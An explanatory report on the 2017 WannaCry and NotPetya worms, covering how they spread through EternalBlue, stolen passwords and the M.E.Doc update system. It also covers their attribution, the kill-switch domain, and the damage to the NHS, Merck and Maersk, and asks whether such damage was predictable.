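# WannaCry and NotPetya: how self-spreading malware caused damage far beyond its targets, and whether such damage can be predicted

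## What are computer worms, and what happened in May and June 2017?

WannaCry and NotPetya were two malicious programs that spread by themselves across the world in 2017. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, many of them in British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, where, according to the Australian Government, it disrupted banks, power companies, airports and metro services. It then paralysed companies far away, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), gives the usual loss totals of about $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. No one has shown that the makers of the two programs singled out any of the hospitals, ports and factories that suffered most.

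### Worms, exploits and patches

WannaCry and NotPetya were both worms, a type of malware (software written to do harm) that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Unlike an infected email attachment, which someone has to open, a worm can infect any machine that accepts its messages and mishandles them. Each infected machine then looks for others and sends them copies of the worm.

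A worm usually gets in through a flaw in widely used software. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that uses such a flaw to gain access to a machine. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an exploit called EternalBlue, which works against Server Message Block, the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that accompanied the fix, an attacker could run code on a distant machine by sending it specially crafted messages. This kind of flaw is well suited to a worm because nobody at the receiving end has to click on anything.

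A patch is the software maker's fix for a flaw. It protects a machine only after the owner installs it, and many owners take months. An update can break an old program that a factory depends on, or the owner may have forgotten that the machine exists. A network's patch level is the share of its machines that have the fix for a given flaw installed.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable, and displays a demand for money in exchange for the key. A wiper permanently destroys data. WannaCry took the form of ransomware and displayed a demand for about $300 in bitcoin, although US officials later said that paying did not unlock the machines. NotPetya displayed a similar demand, but it was a wiper disguised as ransomware, and victims could not have recovered their data by paying.

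### Why reach depends on patch level and topology

How far a worm spreads depends on the patch level and on the network topology, meaning which machines can connect to which. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 computers, 100 in each of ten offices, and has patched 80% of the machines in every office. If any computer can connect to any other, a worm that lands on one unpatched machine can infect all 200 unpatched machines. If the company has closed the links between its offices, the worm can infect only the 20 in that office. The vulnerable population, meaning the machines that have the flaw and that the worm can reach, is 200 in the first case and 20 in the second. Raising the patch level to 95% would reduce these numbers to 50 and 5.

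Suppose the worm can also collect passwords from the machines it infects and use them to log in to others. A patched computer still accepts a valid password. In the worst case, once the worm has infected its first machine, it spreads to all 1,000 machines in the connected company and 100 in the divided one, even if 95% of the machines are patched.

Steinberg and colleagues describe how NotPetya's makers combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that retrieves Windows passwords from a computer's memory, so that the worm could also enter machines without the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. They trace Maersk's exposure to a computer in Odessa that ran Ukrainian tax software. Maersk's IT managers had already warned of "insufficient network segmentation", or too few barriers between parts of the network, and the worm spread from Ukraine through the company's operations worldwide. One of the servers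 that control who may log in survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office offline, not because it had been patched.

### From the patch to the outbreaks

EternalBlue came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the agency found the flaw, built the exploit and kept both secret for five years before losing control of them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members remain unidentified, advertised a list of stolen tools in January 2017. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. The group made a large set of the tools freely available online on 14 April, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

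Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reported that its engineers had examined the release and that updates already covered EternalBlue and most of the other exploits. The timing looked odd, and Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft normally credits whoever reports a flaw but had credited no one for this patch. The January list had shown the NSA what was about to come out, so the obvious guess was that the agency had warned Microsoft. Steinberg and colleagues repeat this guess with a "reportedly", and the evidence supports little more than that.

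WannaCry struck 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. The update had protected newer versions of Windows wherever owners had installed it, as Microsoft stressed two days into the outbreak in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). Microsoft did not issue a general fix for Windows XP and other retired versions until 13 May, the day after the outbreak began. NotPetya came 46 days after WannaCry, when the patch was fifteen weeks old. WannaCry had already shown what the exploit could do, but millions of systems still lacked the update, according to Steinberg and colleagues.

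The flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited was no longer a "zero-day" when they appeared, although it has been called one. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. EternalBlue, the exploit both worms used, had relied on a zero-day for years, until Microsoft released a free fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. The novelty of the exploit therefore does not explain why the damage was hard to foresee.

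The leak led to a public dispute. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accused governments of "stockpiling" flaws that they could not keep safe. Seven months later, a reporter at the White House asked Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, how much of the blame for WannaCry lay with the NSA. "No, not at all," he answered. He said that the government reports almost 90% of the flaws it finds to software makers. When another reporter asked whether this flaw had been among the rest, he did not answer directly, saying instead that the attackers had put their tool together from several sources.

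### Attribution and denials

Bossert was speaking on 19 December 2017, at the briefing where the United States formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry. He said investigators had linked the attack to tools, working habits and infrastructure that they already knew to be North Korean, but that he could not share some of the evidence. The same day, the UK Foreign Office said in *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, was "highly likely" to be responsible. It reported that the attack had affected 300,000 computers in 150 countries and that the victims included 48 National Health Service trusts. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan also blamed North Korea.

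In September 2018 American prosecutors made public a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes him as a programmer for a government front company and a member of the team behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. It ties WannaCry to that team through shared code and through infrastructure used in the team's earlier operations. North Korea rejected the claims. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the original accusation "absurd" and a "grave political provocation", according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017). After the charges, an official dismissed Park as a "non-entity", according to SecurityWeek.

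Ukraine was the first government to accuse Russia of NotPetya. Within days of the attack, in July 2017, its security service blamed Russia and linked the attack to the hackers who had hit the country's power grid the previous December. Britain and the United States also blamed Russia on 15 February 2018. In *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the UK Foreign Office said its experts judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, a somewhat more confident wording than they had used for WannaCry. The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine.

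Neither statement named anyone more specific than "the Russian military". In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accuse four of the six of writing components of NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The European Union had sanctioned the same organisation that July, as CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, noted. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had "categorically" denied the 2018 accusation and called it baseless, according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018). In response to the 2020 charges, he spoke of "rampant Russophobia", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Russia Dismisses Hacking Allegations as ‘Russophobia’*.

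All seven defendants are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them, and outsiders cannot check the secret evidence. Still, several governments publicly backed each accusation, and Microsoft had also traced WannaCry to North Korea. The attackers' identities matter less than their aims for judging whether the damage was predictable, because which victims count as bystanders depends on what the attackers were trying to do.

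### Two senses of "collateral"

Collateral damage is harm to systems, organisations or people other than the intended target. The UK Foreign Office said that NotPetya's primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that the worm's "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread to other European and Russian businesses. By this account, the harm outside Ukraine was collateral damage in much the same sense as the military uses the term.

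The line between targets and bystanders is blurry. Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. If they are right, Maersk, which filed taxes there, was closer to a target than a bystander. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, is much harder to fit into such a plan. It lost the computers behind its cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, according to US prosecutors. Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned energy companies that NotPetya also hit, are even harder to explain as targets. If the Russian military did release the worm, those two infections are the best evidence that it spread where its senders did not want it to.

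WannaCry had no known specific target. When a reporter at Bossert's briefing remarked that the map of infections was "all over the place", Bossert agreed that "what discriminates on the map is not the intent of the attacker". He said that the quality of the victims' defences had decided who suffered, and that Russia and China had fared badly. The two governments that led the accusation did not agree on a motive. Bossert thought that the attackers wanted havoc and that the ransom money was a side benefit, while the British minister spoke of North Korea using its hackers to get around sanctions, which suggests that money was the main aim.

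On either reading, any computer would do, so the machines WannaCry hit cannot be divided into intended and accidental targets. Its collateral damage was the harm to people who owned none of those machines, such as patients whose hospital could not open their records. A forecaster could therefore have tried to predict how much of NotPetya's damage would fall outside Ukraine, but only the total damage for WannaCry.

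### Yield, and the question for worms

Engineers can answer this kind of question well for bombs. A bomb's yield is a single measure of its destructive power, and it is the same wherever the bomb explodes. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, and it would have released the same amount over open sea. The number of deaths depends on what lies underneath. But before the aircraft takes off, a planner can use the yield and the height of the explosion to estimate how strong the blast will be at each distance, and therefore how far away ordinary buildings must be to stay standing.

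In the week of WannaCry, Brad Smith compared the leak of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, as Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison is fair as a complaint about careless storage, but it is a poor guide to damage. A missile has one warhead of known size and can be used only once. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue had code that would achieve nothing on a fully patched network but could open every machine on an unpatched one. Distance offered no protection, since an office on another continent could be one connection away. Each machine that a worm infects also adds to its capacity to infect more.

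Engineers can predict a bomb's yield because it follows from a design they know. Can anyone make a similar prediction about a worm before its release? Even an upper limit on its spread or the losses it causes would be useful, if someone could defend that limit in advance. This is difficult because a worm's reach depends partly on its code and partly on the patch levels and connections of other people's networks, which the owners often do not know themselves.

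## How did WannaCry spread, and what stopped it?

Each time WannaCry entered a machine, it first tried to contact a web address, and it encrypted files and tried to spread only if the attempt failed. The worm spread for more than seven hours on 12 May 2017 before a researcher registered the address and new copies began to shut themselves down. To predict the damage, a forecaster would have needed to know when someone would register the address, as well as every machine's patch level and network links.

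### The steps of an infection

Lee, Mercer and colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos analysed the code during the outbreak. A new copy of WannaCry first requested a page from a long, random-looking domain (a website's name, such as example.com). If a server answered, the program exited. Otherwise, it installed itself to run whenever the machine started, then ran two searches at once for machines that accepted connections for Windows file sharing. One search tried every address on the machine's own part of the local network, and the other tried random internet addresses.

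When the worm found such a machine, it used EternalBlue to break in and install DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a hidden way to run programs on someone else's machine) from the same NSA leak. It then used the backdoor to copy itself to the machine and run the copy, which made its own request to the domain. If an earlier intruder had already installed DoublePulsar, the worm used the existing backdoor.

A separate component encrypted documents, photographs, databases and other common file types. It reached every drive the machine could access, including USB sticks and shared network folders, so people could lose files on a server the worm had never infected. It also deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps and displayed the ransom note. Lee and colleagues suspected that different people had written the spreading and encrypting parts, and pointed out that the same structure could deliver other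 malware.

The random search carried WannaCry from one organisation to another, and the local search spread it within each one. An organisation could block the random search by setting its firewall to refuse file-sharing connections from the internet, but one exposed machine was enough for the local search to begin behind the firewall.

WannaCry did not always infect the exposed, unpatched machines it attacked. *WannaCry* (2017), a report by the security company Kryptos Logic from two weeks into the outbreak, describes laboratory tests that needed several attempts to infect a Windows 7 machine. EternalBlue corrupts the target's memory in a way that works only some of the time, and WannaCry moved on after five failures. The number of vulnerable machines is therefore only an upper limit on how many a worm will infect.

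### How one domain stopped the encryption

A kill switch is a condition that makes malware stop. WannaCry stopped if it received an answer from the domain. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, registered the domain without knowing that this would trigger the kill switch. Writing as MalwareTech (2017), he explained in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* that his job was to track botnets, networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely. These machines contact a domain for instructions. If nobody owns the domain, a researcher can register it and count the machines that connect. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

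At about 2:30 p.m. on 12 May, he saw reports of hospitals in trouble across Britain. He obtained a copy of the worm, saw it contact an unregistered domain, and registered the domain to measure the outbreak. The domain went live shortly after 4 p.m.

At first, nobody understood what registering the domain had done. An analyst at Talos asked Hutchins for his copy of the worm and could not get it to do anything. A colleague of Hutchins read the code and told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, of the security company Proofpoint, posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm on a test machine. It did nothing while the domain was reachable, but when he blocked the domain and ran the same file again, it encrypted the machine.

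Once the kill-switch domain began answering, each new copy of WannaCry that could reach it exited before it could encrypt files or search for other machines. The worm could still break into unpatched machines, and files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted. According to Kryptos Logic, some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain, presumably because they took it for part of the attack. Blocking it would have removed this protection from their own users.

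### Why the code contained the check

One theory is that WannaCry's makers added the check so they could stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins came to prefer another theory, that the check was a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, a sealed test system that imitates the internet by answering requests for any domain, even one that does not exist. Malware can detect such a sandbox by requesting an unregistered domain, then exit if it gets an answer, before anyone sees what it does. Necurs, an older trojan, used a safer form of this trick. It requested five random domains and exited only if all five returned the same internet address. WannaCry always requested the same domain, so once that domain was registered, the worm exited on every machine that could reach it, as if the machine were a sandbox.

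Grooten (2017) found neither theory convincing in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*. He argued that malware researchers routinely register unowned domains, so anyone competent would have expected this one to be taken quickly, and that there are much better ways to stop a worm or detect a sandbox. This is a good objection if the makers were competent. The sandbox theory requires only a careless programmer, which makes it somewhat more likely, but nobody outside the team knows. Even if the makers did intend a kill switch, anyone could have triggered it before they did by registering the domain.

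### What would have happened without it

Kryptos Logic ran the server behind the domain, so it could count the requests. It estimated that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration, and that the worm broke into another two to three million over the next two weeks without encrypting them. The company thought the total could have reached tens of millions without the kill switch.

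These estimates are based on about 727,000 internet addresses from which WannaCry had contacted the domain. The number of machines could be higher, because a whole office can share one address. It could also be lower, because some machines change address from day to day, and the worm could break into the same unpatched machine repeatedly, since a copy that had exited left nothing behind to prevent this. Kryptos Logic allowed for these effects, but relied more on assumptions than on measurements.

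The blocked infections are also an unreliable basis for estimating what would have happened otherwise. When WannaCry encrypts a computer, the owner notices and colleagues start disconnecting and patching theirs, but a blocked infection goes unnoticed. Some of the machines that WannaCry entered in those two weeks were probably still vulnerable only because their owners had seen no damage. The figure of "tens of millions" is a guess, though a considerably larger outbreak still seems very likely, since vulnerable machines were plentiful and the worm was still finding them.

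The protection could also have failed. Attackers, some of them using a large botnet called Mirai, repeatedly flooded the server with traffic. If they had knocked it offline during the first two days, the worm would have resumed encrypting. Hutchins warned on 13 May that anyone could remove the check and release WannaCry again. Altered versions appeared about a day into the outbreak, but they still had the check, only with new domains, and researchers registered those before the copies could spread far. In August 2018, a later variant forced the chipmaker TSMC to temporarily shut several of its factories in Taiwan.

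### England's health service

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018) is the most detailed public account of the harm to one group of victims, England's National Health Service (NHS). The office audits British government spending for Parliament. Trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and ambulance services, began reporting problems late in the morning of 12 May. NHS England, which led the response, declared a major incident at 4 p.m. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts.

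| What happened | Number of trusts |
|---|---|
| WannaCry infected devices and locked staff out of them | 34 |
| Disruption, but not counted as infected | 46 |
| Systems contacted the kill-switch domain, but staff kept access to their devices | 21 |
| None of the above on record | 135 |

These are the revised figures from April 2018. The original report, from October 2017, listed 81 affected trusts, 37 of them locked out, and the National Audit Office's web summary still uses the original numbers. NHS England had wrongly listed three trusts as infected when they had only suffered disruption. The counts are based largely on the trusts' own reports, and a few of the 46 did have some infected devices.

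NHS England therefore did not count most of the affected trusts as infected. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, because no central advice had reached them in time. Others disconnected from N3, the broadband network that links all NHS sites in England. Others could not open patient records because they shared a system with an infected trust that had switched it off. Staff went back to pen and paper. A forecast that correctly identified every trust WannaCry would infect would still have missed more than half of the trusts it disrupted.

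WannaCry also infected 595 general practitioner (GP) practices, where most patients first see a doctor, and eight other organisations. In hospitals it infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, only 1% of the total. But trusts disconnected other machines to protect them, and some trusts could not send scans to the doctors who needed them. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals.

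NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations. That number left out follow-up outpatient appointments and any cancellations that trusts found after 18 May, so NHS England used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. The estimate is much less exact than it looks, and it excludes GP appointments, which nobody counted. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and the NHS had not worked out what the disruption cost.

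### Unpatched Windows 7, not XP

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the March patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which looked like the obvious weak point because Microsoft had stopped supporting it in 2014.

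This finding alone does not show that XP was safer, because more than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, which would have accounted for most infections even if WannaCry had spread equally well on both. Laboratory tests by Kryptos Logic provide better evidence. When the company let WannaCry attack two versions of XP over a network, it infected neither, though one of them sometimes crashed. The company then installed the DoublePulsar backdoor on the XP machines by hand to make infection easier, but they still crashed and restarted without becoming infected. A crash is still harmful on a hospital scanner, but a crashed machine does not spread the worm. Kryptos Logic concluded that XP had contributed little to the total number of infections.

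To estimate the vulnerable population, a forecaster would therefore have needed to know how many ordinary, supported computers were unpatched, rather than how many computers were obsolete. The Department of Health did not know this, and according to the National Audit Office, it had no formal way of checking whether trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed. Most of them were not among the trusts that were locked out, so a failed inspection did little to predict which hospitals WannaCry would disable.

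Other indicators were not much better at predicting infection. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, as rated by the health regulator. Size had some connection to infection, as 23 of the 34 locked-out trusts employed more staff than the median trust. Large trusts have more machines for the worm to find and infect, whether it searches at random or on the local network. Some also told the auditors that they struggled to combine computer systems after mergers.

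### The hour of infection

Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in either the North or the Midlands and East, two of NHS England's four regions. These two regions held somewhat more than half of England's population, so an even spread would have put about 20 of the 34 there. NHS England believes more organisations there suffered because WannaCry reached them early on 12 May, before the kill switch was activated. It does not think security was worse in these regions.

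This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The report does not give the hour at which the worm reached each trust, and one of its notes says only that timing may "partially" explain the pattern. At 21 trusts, systems contacted the domain but nobody was locked out. These trusts would support NHS England's explanation if WannaCry had entered them after the domain was registered, but some may have contacted it as part of their own security work, and NHS England does not know which. The worm could also have produced a cluster by spreading between neighbouring trusts through shared systems.

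Kryptos Logic recorded a clearer case at a large organisation it did not name. WannaCry first got in on 18 May, six days after the outbreak began. By 25 May the organisation had sent the domain nearly 150,000 requests, from which Kryptos Logic estimated that at least 15,000 machines were infected. A week earlier, that many infections would have made the organisation one of the worst-hit victims in the world, but the worm encrypted nothing there because the domain responded.

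The same code could therefore shut down a hospital's systems at noon and do no visible harm to equally vulnerable networks that evening. Grooten is probably right that someone was bound to register the domain sooner or later, but the timing was a matter of chance and depended on when a man on holiday finished his lunch. It also mattered that WannaCry struck on a Friday, because GP practices mostly close at weekends. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had installed the necessary patches, before most of their patients could have noticed a problem.

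### WannaCry since 2017

The worm kept circulating. By December 2017 Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million requests to the domain, and at least 100 million more were arriving each month. Each request marked a successful break-in, and one machine could account for many. The company offered several explanations for why the worm persisted. Some organisations set up new computers from copies of Windows made before the patch, and a neighbouring infected machine could infect them before their first update. Changes to a firewall could expose machines that had been safe, and a single American cloud provider seems to have produced six million requests in two days that July. The kill switch probably also helped, because owners who saw no damage had little reason to look for an infection.

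More than two years after the outbreak, Mackenzie wrote in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security company Sophos, that WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers worldwide. In the second quarter of 2026, nine years after Microsoft released the patch, software from the Russian security company Kaspersky protected 71,860 users from ransomware. Of these, 7.14%, or about 5,100, had encountered WannaCry, more than any other named family of ransomware, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. WannaCry's share was 5.87% in *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*, but it may have risen because other ransomware declined. Kaspersky counts only attacks on its own customers, and its software blocked these, so the number of machines that WannaCry still infects elsewhere is unknown.

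## How did NotPetya get from Ukrainian tax software into companies worldwide?

The attackers planted NotPetya inside organisations through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. Each copy then searched the organisation's internal network for other computers to infect, but did not search the internet as WannaCry had. Several multinationals had their Ukrainian office and their headquarters on the same network, so the worm could spread from Odessa to offices on other continents in minutes.

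### The M.E.Doc updates

Intellect Service, a Ukrainian software firm, makes the tax program M.E.Doc. According to Steinberg and colleagues, about a million businesses used it, or 80% of those in the country. Foreign companies that filed taxes in Ukraine used it too. Computers running M.E.Doc regularly checked Intellect Service's server for new versions and installed what it sent. Anyone who controlled that server could therefore run software inside all of these businesses without tricking an employee into opening an email. An attack of this kind is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through a trusted supplier's software.

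The attackers could tamper with the updates by April 2017. ESET, a Slovak security company, examined every M.E.Doc update from that year and found a backdoor in at least three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET thought the attackers must have had the program's source code, since they had built the backdoor into one of M.E.Doc's own components. The backdoor collected email passwords and the official number that identifies each company in Ukraine. It contacted M.E.Doc's real server for instructions every two minutes, in messages that resembled ordinary update checks, so a company watching its network traffic would have noticed little unusual.

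The first of these updates came out on the day the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. The attackers therefore did not need the leak to get into Ukrainian companies, although the worm they later sent by the same route used the leaked exploit.

The attackers did not fully control who had the backdoor. On 18 May they used it to send out a different ransomware program, which infected few machines. ESET suggested that Intellect Service had accidentally spoiled the attack by releasing a clean update on 17 May. Most customers who installed that update would have lost the backdoor a day before the attackers tried to use it. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the dates. Intellect Service released seven clean updates between 17 May and 21 June, about one every five or six days. NotPetya came five days after the last backdoored version. If the firm had released another clean update on 26 June,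 the worm might have started from far fewer places.

### The release on 27 June

Cisco Talos sent investigators to Ukraine two days after the attack, and Intellect Service gave them its server logs. On the morning of 27 June, someone logged in to the server with an administrator's stolen password and changed the settings so that it passed customers' update requests to another machine. According to Lawfare's summary of the US charges, that machine was in France and the hackers controlled it. The backdoor on customers' computers then received NotPetya instead of a reply about updates.

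The diversion began at 09:12 UTC, shortly after noon in Ukraine, and ended at 12:31, when the attackers restored the original settings. Talos recorded no newly infected organisations outside that period. The attackers wiped the machine in France that evening.

Talos concluded that every installation of NotPetya had come through M.E.Doc, and Microsoft independently recorded M.E.Doc's updater starting the malware at about 10:30 GMT. On the day of the attack, many people thought the worm was also arriving by email, and *Live Incident Blog* (Lewis, 2017), a security researcher's running commentary, reported signs of infected emails and office documents. Talos later suggested that these reports arose because some of the first victims also had Lokibot, an unrelated program that had probably come by email.

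WannaCry could have started on any exposed machine in the world, but anyone with Intellect Service's customer records could have listed in advance the organisations where NotPetya might start. The records would not have shown how many other machines each customer's computer could reach.

### Passwords and exploits

A new copy of NotPetya first searched the internal network for other computers. If it was running on a domain controller, a server that manages who can log in to a company's network, it could also get the address ranges of other parts of the network and search those. It then had two ways to spread to the computers it found.

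One way NotPetya spread was by logging in to other computers. Windows keeps the login details of recent users in memory so that they do not have to retype their passwords for every shared folder. NotPetya carried a tool much like Mimikatz that extracted these details. It used them to copy itself to other machines through ordinary file sharing, then ran the copies with standard remote administration tools.

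The other way was to break in with EternalBlue or EternalRomance, a second exploit from the same leak. Microsoft's March patch had fixed the flaws behind both. Igal Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, found that NotPetya used the exploits when stolen logins failed. Maersk's technology chief has described the opposite order, but a machine was lost if either method succeeded.

As Lewis warned on the day of the attack, NotPetya could infect even fully patched machines, since these still accept a valid password. The worm could use an exploit to enter one unpatched computer, find an administrator's password in that computer's memory, and use the password to enter patched computers across the company.

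A company could estimate how many of its machines were vulnerable to WannaCry by counting those that lacked the patch. For NotPetya, it also had to know whose passwords were in each machine's memory. An ordinary employee's login might give access to only a few computers, while a domain administrator's gives access to almost all of them. In Gofman's laboratory tests, the worm tried only the account it was already running under and one other, apparently the last one in memory. How far it spread through a network could therefore depend on who had most recently logged in to a single machine. That changes from day to day, and few companies track it.

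NotPetya did not use the exploits if it detected Symantec's antivirus program, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* (2017). Two networks with identical patches and connections could therefore have had different outcomes because they ran different antivirus software.

### Out of Ukraine without using the internet

Lewis saw NotPetya contact only other machines on the internal network, never random internet addresses. The security company Symantec likewise found that it mainly searched local addresses, as eWeek reported. These are the main differences from WannaCry:

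| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way into an organisation | Machines that accepted file-sharing connections from the internet | M.E.Doc's update system |
| Where it searched for more machines | The local network and random internet addresses | Internal networks |
| How it entered them | EternalBlue, or a backdoor already on the machine | Stolen passwords, EternalBlue and EternalRomance |
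| Effect of the March patch | Blocked the exploit | Blocked the exploits but not the passwords |
| What limited it | The kill-switch domain | A restart after an hour at most, after which the worm did not run again |

Lewis inferred from the way NotPetya searched for machines to infect that it would spread quickly inside networks but was unlikely to get out of them. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, suggests that its makers confined it to internal networks "probably to make it more targeted". If that was the plan, it failed because a multinational's internal network can cross many borders. A company with offices in 100 countries may connect them all through a single internal network, so NotPetya could spread from Ukraine to New Jersey without leaving that network.

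NotPetya reached Merck through a server in Ukraine that automatically checked for M.E.Doc updates, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ruling on Merck's insurance claim. Within 90 seconds of the first infection, the worm had spread to about 10,000 of Merck's machines around the world. After five minutes it had infected about 20,000, and eventually more than 40,000. The rate fell from over 100 machines a second at first to fewer than 50 a second over the next three and a half minutes, perhaps because the worm had already infected the machines that were easiest to reach.

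NotPetya restarted each machine 10 to 60 minutes after infecting it, and Microsoft believed that this time limit had reduced the worm's overall reach. The limit did little for Merck because the worm could infect 20,000 machines in five minutes, before the first restarts.

Early in the outbreak, Talos noticed infections at organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine. Some of these probably had a small office there. Others, perhaps including the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania, may have been infected over a private connection to a company that already had the worm. Such connections are common between firms and their suppliers, and a worm that searches "internal" addresses can spread through them into another organisation's network.

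### Why paying did not help

Some victims paid the ransom within hours, but NotPetya did not give the attackers what they would have needed to unlock a machine.

In working ransomware, the note on the screen includes a code tied to the key for that particular machine. The victim sends the code with the payment, and the criminals use it to find or calculate the key. NotPetya encrypted many of the files on a machine, then restarted it and encrypted the index that Windows uses to find files on the disk. The code it displayed after the restart was a string of random characters unconnected to the key for the index, so the attackers could not have used it to work out the key even if they had wanted to. According to Lawfare, US prosecutors also said in their charges that the hackers themselves could not have restored the data.

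The damage varied between machines. Where NotPetya found Kaspersky's antivirus program, it overwrote the beginning of the disk. On computers with Secure Boot, which blocks altered start-up software, the index survived and a standard repair could get Windows running again. Files the worm had encrypted before the restart stayed encrypted, however.

Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, has said that Microsoft found a way to break the encryption on the company's machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. It worked on only one machine at a time, so Maersk decided to rebuild its systems instead. If Banks is right, the damage was not strictly irreversible, but reversing it was impractical for a company with tens of thousands of disabled computers.

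### Maersk

Maersk ran 76 ports and 800 ships in 2017, with almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Banks, then its tech chief, described the NotPetya attack on the company in a 2019 talk, covered in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, and again in 2025.

NotPetya entered Maersk through the server that ran M.E.Doc for its Ukrainian business. Maersk was about to move this server to the cloud, and the day before the attack a domain administrator logged in, made an inventory of its contents and logged out. The administrator's login details were therefore the first that NotPetya stole. According to Banks, it infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, at which point "it basically ran out of things to infect".

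Banks said that Maersk had been "patched appropriately" against EternalBlue, but this may not have been true of every machine. Steinberg and colleagues report that some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft had stopped supporting years earlier, and that IT managers had complained about the company's patching. The worm could use a domain administrator's password to spread even to patched machines.

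Banks estimates that NotPetya would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had given its administrators their powers for short periods instead of permanently. This is a guess, and Banks had a lesson he wanted to teach. Still, it implies that changing how one company managed administrator access could have cut infections by a factor of more than 100, with the same worm and the same patch level. It also suggests that the timing of the inventory mattered. If the administrator had done it a week later, NotPetya might have found a much less powerful login on that server, though it could have found an administrator's password somewhere else soon afterwards.

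Barriers inside the network would also have helped. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security, but the company never carried it out because the work did not count towards the targets that determined IT executives' pay.

NotPetya had done most of its damage before anyone could respond. Steinberg and colleagues say staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, while Banks has said six to eight. When a team checked the headquarters in Copenhagen, eight of its 3,492 computers were working.

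#### Ports on paper

The attack paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Cranes stood still because nobody knew which container should go where, lorries queued at the gates, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the contents spoiled. Customers could not book shipments. After a few days, employees began keeping records on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and their personal Gmail accounts.

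Banks nevertheless said that 95% of containers arrived on time. He credited the port authorities, who let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs paperwork afterwards. The figure is hard to reconcile with ports that stood idle for days, and it is unclear how Maersk measured it. Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief in 2018, said that during the recovery Maersk could not tell what was in its containers or how to deliver them, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019).

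#### The domain controller that survived

Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, but it had lost its domain controllers. Each of the roughly 150 controllers held a copy of the records of who could log in and what they could use. Maersk had set them up to restore one another after a failure, which protected against a broken server or a fire in one office, but not against a worm that destroyed every connected copy at once.

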